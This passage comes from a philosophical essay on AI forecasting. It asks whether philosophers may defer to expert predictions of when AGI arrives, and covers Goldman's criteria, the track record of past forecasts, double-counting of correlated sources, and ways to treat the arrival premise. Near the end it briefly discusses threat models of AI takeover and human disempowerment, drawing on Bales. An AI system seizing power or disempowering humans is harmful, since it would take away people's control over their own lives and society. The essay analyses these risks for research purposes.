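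Critical papers published since then focus more on money, language and power than on AI's limits. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that companies and investors use uncertainty about the future to present building AGI as a moral duty. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives and that those deaths would be "a form of murder". *The Compulsory Imaginary* is about rhetoric. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the charge that AI safety has its roots in eugenics. It adds that a focus on human extinction excludes harms to particular groups, such as Black people, from the risks that count as existential, and that fear of an apocalypse drives people to build AGI first.

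None of these charges depends on AI being weak, so the recent advances don't refute them. The charges also give no reason to expect AGI later. The claim that AI's abilities were mostly an illusion has become harder to defend since 2024. Critics who object to a few companies holding so much power have more reason to worry if AI is capable.

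## May philosophers rely on other people's forecasts?

If Bales is right that philosophers are often poorly placed to answer empirical questions about AI, they have to take the date in the arrival premise from somebody else. Philosophers of physics do something similar when they cite experiments they couldn't run. But physicists mostly agree about those experiments and have a long record of successful predictions, while AI forecasters' estimates differ by decades.

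The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that a layperson who can't assess an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

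An outsider who can't follow an argument in detail can still notice when one side keeps answering objections and the other doesn't. Neither side has such a clear lead in the debate about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 experts and generalist forecasters tried to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. In the institute's larger tournament of 2022, few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. These forecasts concern catastrophe as well as arrival, but arguments are no more likely to settle the dispute over arrival if, as Fisher and Severini hold, that dispute depends on assumptions about history.

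Philosophers can't settle the question by looking at credentials either, because people with different credentials give different answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts on how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a philosopher's choice of which group to count as the experts partly determines the answer.

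Interests are easier for an outsider to check. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This kind of evidence helps most when one side has nothing to gain, but AI companies, safety organisations and academic critics all have something at stake. Goldman also warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect.

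### Does building AI make someone good at forecasting it?

For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and can use them to answer new questions about it. Someone can therefore be an expert on training language models without being an expert on when AGI will arrive.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) summarises psychological research on when expert judgement works. Experts do well on tasks that they repeat often, that can be broken into parts and that give quick feedback. An AI researcher who expects a change to improve a model can find out within days or weeks. But a forecast of when AGI will first arrive concerns a single event, and the same researcher gets no feedback on it until the forecast date passes.

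Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People who build AI should be fairly good at predicting grind, but insights are much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age hinted that nobody was about to prove it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the computer-checked proof found with Claude, a kind of AI that didn't exist when they wrote in 2012. A forecast based on grind is only as good as the case that AGI needs no further insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often failed to make that case.

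Technical knowledge is more useful for assessing Dung's first premise than for most forecasts, because the premise is about what would happen if people tried hard to build the AI. A researcher doesn't have to predict wars, laws or investors' mood to judge what such an effort could achieve. But the premise also includes the claim that the resulting AI would defeat humanity if it tried. AI researchers have no obvious advantage on that question over specialists in military strategy, computer security or government.

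### How good were past predictions?

Goldman suggests that track records may be an outsider's best evidence of expertise. Most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. This method is hard to apply to AGI forecasts, because we won't be able to check them until we no longer need them.

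We can at least check old forecasts that have failed. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they classified as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives. Among 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

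Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. This would be a strong reason not to defer to experts, but it came from a misreading of a spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they took to identify experts actually recorded how each prediction was justified. "Expert authority" meant that it rested on an expert's intuition, whether the forecaster's own or somebody else's. Some people therefore appeared in both groups, including I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake. Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters using an edited version of the data, and AI Impacts published the results in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

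| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

So the groups did differ, although the data are sparse and the table doesn't show which group was right. The correction doesn't affect the other findings, which were that forecasters disagreed widely and that many of them, whatever the year, thought human-level AI was about twenty years away. If people say "in twenty years" in every decade, most of them will be wrong, but those who say it in the right decade will be right. The pattern is a good reason to give such a forecast little weight when it comes without supporting evidence, but it is no reason to think that human-level AI is still far away.

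Other fields provide some evidence about long-range forecasting. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

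These results count against complete scepticism, such as Mizrahi's claim in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even chance. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately gave the forecasters a "sporting chance" by choosing things that change slowly, at rates people could estimate from history. AI, by contrast, changes quickly, and there is no historical rate at which civilisations build AGI. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that their samples were small and their measures of expertise crude.

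If accuracy lasts longer where specialists have a short-range advantage, it matters whether AI specialists have one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* assesses the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from bioweapons to AI. Overall, domain experts and superforecasters did equally well. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work with machine-written summaries, the experts had given the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. This suggests that knowing about AI helped, though people who expected rapid progress in everything would also have scored well. Both groups had thought the actual progress unlikely.

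### Counting the same evidence twice

When experts' records are poor, agreement among their forecasts is weaker evidence if the forecasts depend on one another. Carlsmith, for example, cites Cotra's model, Metaculus and a survey of researchers. But Cotra's model used Carlsmith's own estimate of the brain's computing power, and anyone forecasting on Metaculus could read both the survey and the model. Bales and colleagues cite a comparison of timelines, but it isn't a separate source of evidence because it brings together forecasts that other people had already made.

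Goldman illustrates the problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Let $H$ be the claim that powerful AI will arrive by some date, and let $X$ and $Y$ be two sources that both support it. Their joint support multiplies the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not-}H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not-}H)}$$

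The second fraction measures what $Y$ adds. If $Y$ would have agreed with $X$ just as often when $X$ was wrong, the fraction equals 1 and $Y$ adds nothing.

Suppose an independent source supports $H$ with a probability of 60% if $H$ is true and 20% if it is false. Support from one such source raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that two more sources support $H$, but each may have copied the first. The table shows how much this possible copying affects the probability of $H$.

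| Chance that each later source copied the first | Each later source multiplies the odds by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 96% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 84% |
| 80% | 1.10 | 78% |
| 100% | 1 | 75% |

Someone who treats three sources as independent, although the later two usually copy an earlier one, will therefore be 96% confident when the evidence supports only 78%. Forecasts of a date have the same problem. If three forecasts each have a standard error of 20 years and are independent, the standard error of their average is about 12 years. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, it is almost 19 years, so the second and third forecasts add little precision.

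The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent unless we have a reason not to. Goldman answers that experts in the same field have usually read and learned from the same people, so it is more natural to assume that they are not independent. Goldman's assumption seems right for AI forecasting, which is a small field.

However, sources that influence each other can still add evidence. If forecasters on Metaculus looked for mistakes in Cotra's model and would have rejected it had they found serious ones, their agreement would add some evidence for it. A philosopher citing several forecasts should find out what data or checking each one adds. Measured growth in computing power and survey results are fairly separate kinds of evidence, but two timelines that both start from that growth rely partly on the same evidence.

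### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

The first way to estimate a risk is to count similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing similar enough to human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the risk from a reliable theory, which works for asteroids because their impacts follow known physical laws. They know of no such theory for AI, and consider the comparisons between brains and computers in AI forecasts far more tenuous than the asteroid calculations. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts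 put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter at 0.25% or less, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

A good track record wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times over. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a standard scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

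They also argue from political legitimacy. In a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the release of AI models therefore owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and it can't give them one by citing a number that nobody can justify.

The argument about tiny probabilities doesn't affect the arrival premise, because few forecasters put the chance of powerful AI this century anywhere near one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor also object less to forecasts of AI milestones, which can provide evidence of a forecaster's skill. Their objection to AGI forecasts is that forecasters have to define AGI narrowly to score them. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accept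 the figure, but they think it means little for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. This objection does apply to the arrival premise, because nobody has a test for "capable of disempowering humanity" and philosophers therefore use forecasts of something easier to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, so defenders of forecasting have to show that the probabilities are useful in practice. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because readers can see over time who predicts AI progress well. It also argues that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. Both arguments defend short-range forecasts of AI progress better than they defend extinction estimates for 2100.

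A reader, Aryeh Englander, made the stronger objection that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or would increase the risk. They say in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. This may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't apply to a philosopher who assigns 60% to the arrival premise, because holding a belief doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

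### Does uncertainty cut both ways?

Dung's defence of the arrival premise relies on a point similar to Englander's, that technology is too hard to predict to justify extreme confidence in either direction.

The claim is true but weak. It rules out probabilities such as 0.1% and 99.9% but leaves almost everything between them, including 5%. Ignorance doesn't justify choosing a number near the middle, as some people think it does, because the middle depends on how we describe the possibilities. Dividing the probability equally between "by 2100" and "not by 2100" gives 50% for arrival by 2100, but dividing it equally among "this century", "next century", "later" and "never" gives 25%. We also don't accept this reasoning elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would take seriously an unsupported forecast that aliens will probably land within ten years, even though we know almost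 nothing about what aliens would do.

Uncertainty about the year does have a more definite effect. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks that the wait for AGI has a median of $m$ years and that its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of arrival by 2070, which is 44 years away, is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(44/m)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The table compares someone whose median is 2050 with someone whose median is 2126.

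| Median year | Low uncertainty ($\sigma = 0.5$) | Higher ($\sigma = 1$) | Very high ($\sigma = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 89% | 73% | 62% |
| 2126 | 5% | 21% | 34% |

As Dung's remark suggests, greater uncertainty moves both people's estimates towards 50%, making the first less confident that AGI will arrive by 2070 and the second less confident that it won't. But it never moves either estimate past 50%, so they still disagree about whether arrival by 2070 is likely. That depends on their medians, which have to come from evidence about AI. The figures also assume that AGI will come eventually. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that it never would should reduce each figure by a fifth, so the 73% would become 58%.

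### Four ways to proceed

A philosopher who needs the arrival premise can defer to a panel's forecast, use a range of probabilities, argue only about what follows if powerful AI arrives, or assess the evidence directly. The table applies these methods to Carlsmith's argument. It keeps his original figures for the other five premises, which multiply to about 7.9%. The range in the table is only an example.

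| Method | Arrival by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the 2026 expert panel | about 60% | about 5% |
| Use a range | 20% to 80% | 1.6% to 6.3% |
| Argue conditionally | no estimate | 7.9% if APS systems arrive |
| Assess the evidence directly | the philosopher's own figure | 7.9% of that figure |

**Deferring to a panel** is quick, and it stops philosophers from choosing the forecast that suits them. But their argument then depends on the panel's definitions. The 60% in the table is for AGI that matches top professionals, not for APS systems or AI that could defeat humanity. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias the whole panel shares. It can also lose information. If two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that justifies 70%, their average is 70%, but the combined evidence justifies about 84%.

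Deferring to a famous researcher has different problems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio take the threat of human extinction from AI seriously, and LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous". Their credentials are about equal, so a philosopher who cites only one of them has in effect chosen the conclusion. A philosopher could instead cite Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, who has thought about the danger for years. But he may have chosen his career because he already believed the danger was serious. A panel avoids some of these problems if its organisers choose the members before hearing their answers.

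Individual forecasters have an advantage over panels because they can explain their reasons and answer objections. A panel's median has no single set of reasons behind it, and in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, few respondents had thought extensively about the question. A philosopher can therefore learn more from Hinton's or Christiano's arguments than from a median, but should then assess the arguments themselves and give little extra weight to who made them. Hinton himself has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists about AI to temperament, and said that he was "mildly depressed".

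**A range of probabilities** shows how weak the evidence is. We might give a 50% probability both to a fair coin landing heads and to AGI arriving by 2060, but we know much more about coins. Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities would use 50% for the coin and something like 20% to 80% for AGI. But an argument that uses a range may no longer support a decision. If a precaution is justified only when the risk is above 3%, a range from 1.6% to 6.3% doesn't settle whether to take it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander replies that the policies should also help if the risk is high, and few policies are likely to help in both cases.

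The ends of the range also need defending, and it is no easier to justify a lower end of 20% than to justify a single figure. Widening the range to 0% to 100% doesn't help. Evidence that triples the odds would move a range of 20% to 80% up to about 43% to 92%, but it would leave a range of 0% to 100% unchanged, so someone who started with that range could never learn anything about AGI from such evidence.

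**Arguing conditionally** suits philosophers' skills best. Bales does this in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, which mostly assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. This analysis doesn't depend on a forecast. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss: AI might illegitimately control what people do, leave them unable to build good lives, or take away humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation. The most radical losses require extremely powerful AI, and Bales calls the case for expecting such AI speculative.

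But a conditional conclusion can't show that anyone is in danger. "If powerful AI arrives, there is a 7.9% chance of catastrophe" could be true even if powerful AI were impossible. Readers have to estimate the probability of arrival themselves before they can decide how much the conclusion matters. The condition also has to include a rough arrival date, since the time available to prepare affects the risk.

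Dung tries to **assess the evidence directly**, using the record of language models. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) explains that Goldman and later writers preferred to assess the experts because a novice who tries to settle the question is competing with people who have far more training. Dung's comparison of GPT-4 with human-level reasoning shows the danger. The comparison looked right when judged by exam scores but not by the length of tasks that models could complete, and a specialist in measuring AI would have been more likely to notice this. Philosophers can make mistakes here too. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examine five well-known cases, including Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI and John Searle's Chinese Room argument. They conclude that experts are generally overconfident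 and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

The case for philosophers making their own forecasts anyway is that there may be no experts on AGI forecasting of the kind Goldman describes. Deferring makes sense when somebody else knows much more about the question, and nobody has a record of predicting AGI correctly. Much of the relevant evidence has also become easier for outsiders to check. Philosophers in 2012 had to ask researchers what AI might one day do, but now they can give a model a week's worth of philosophical work and judge the result. They still need specialists to tell them how fast computing power is growing or whether a benchmark is sound, and specialists get regular feedback on those questions. But specialists, like philosophers, aren't trained to infer from those facts when dangerous AI will arrive.
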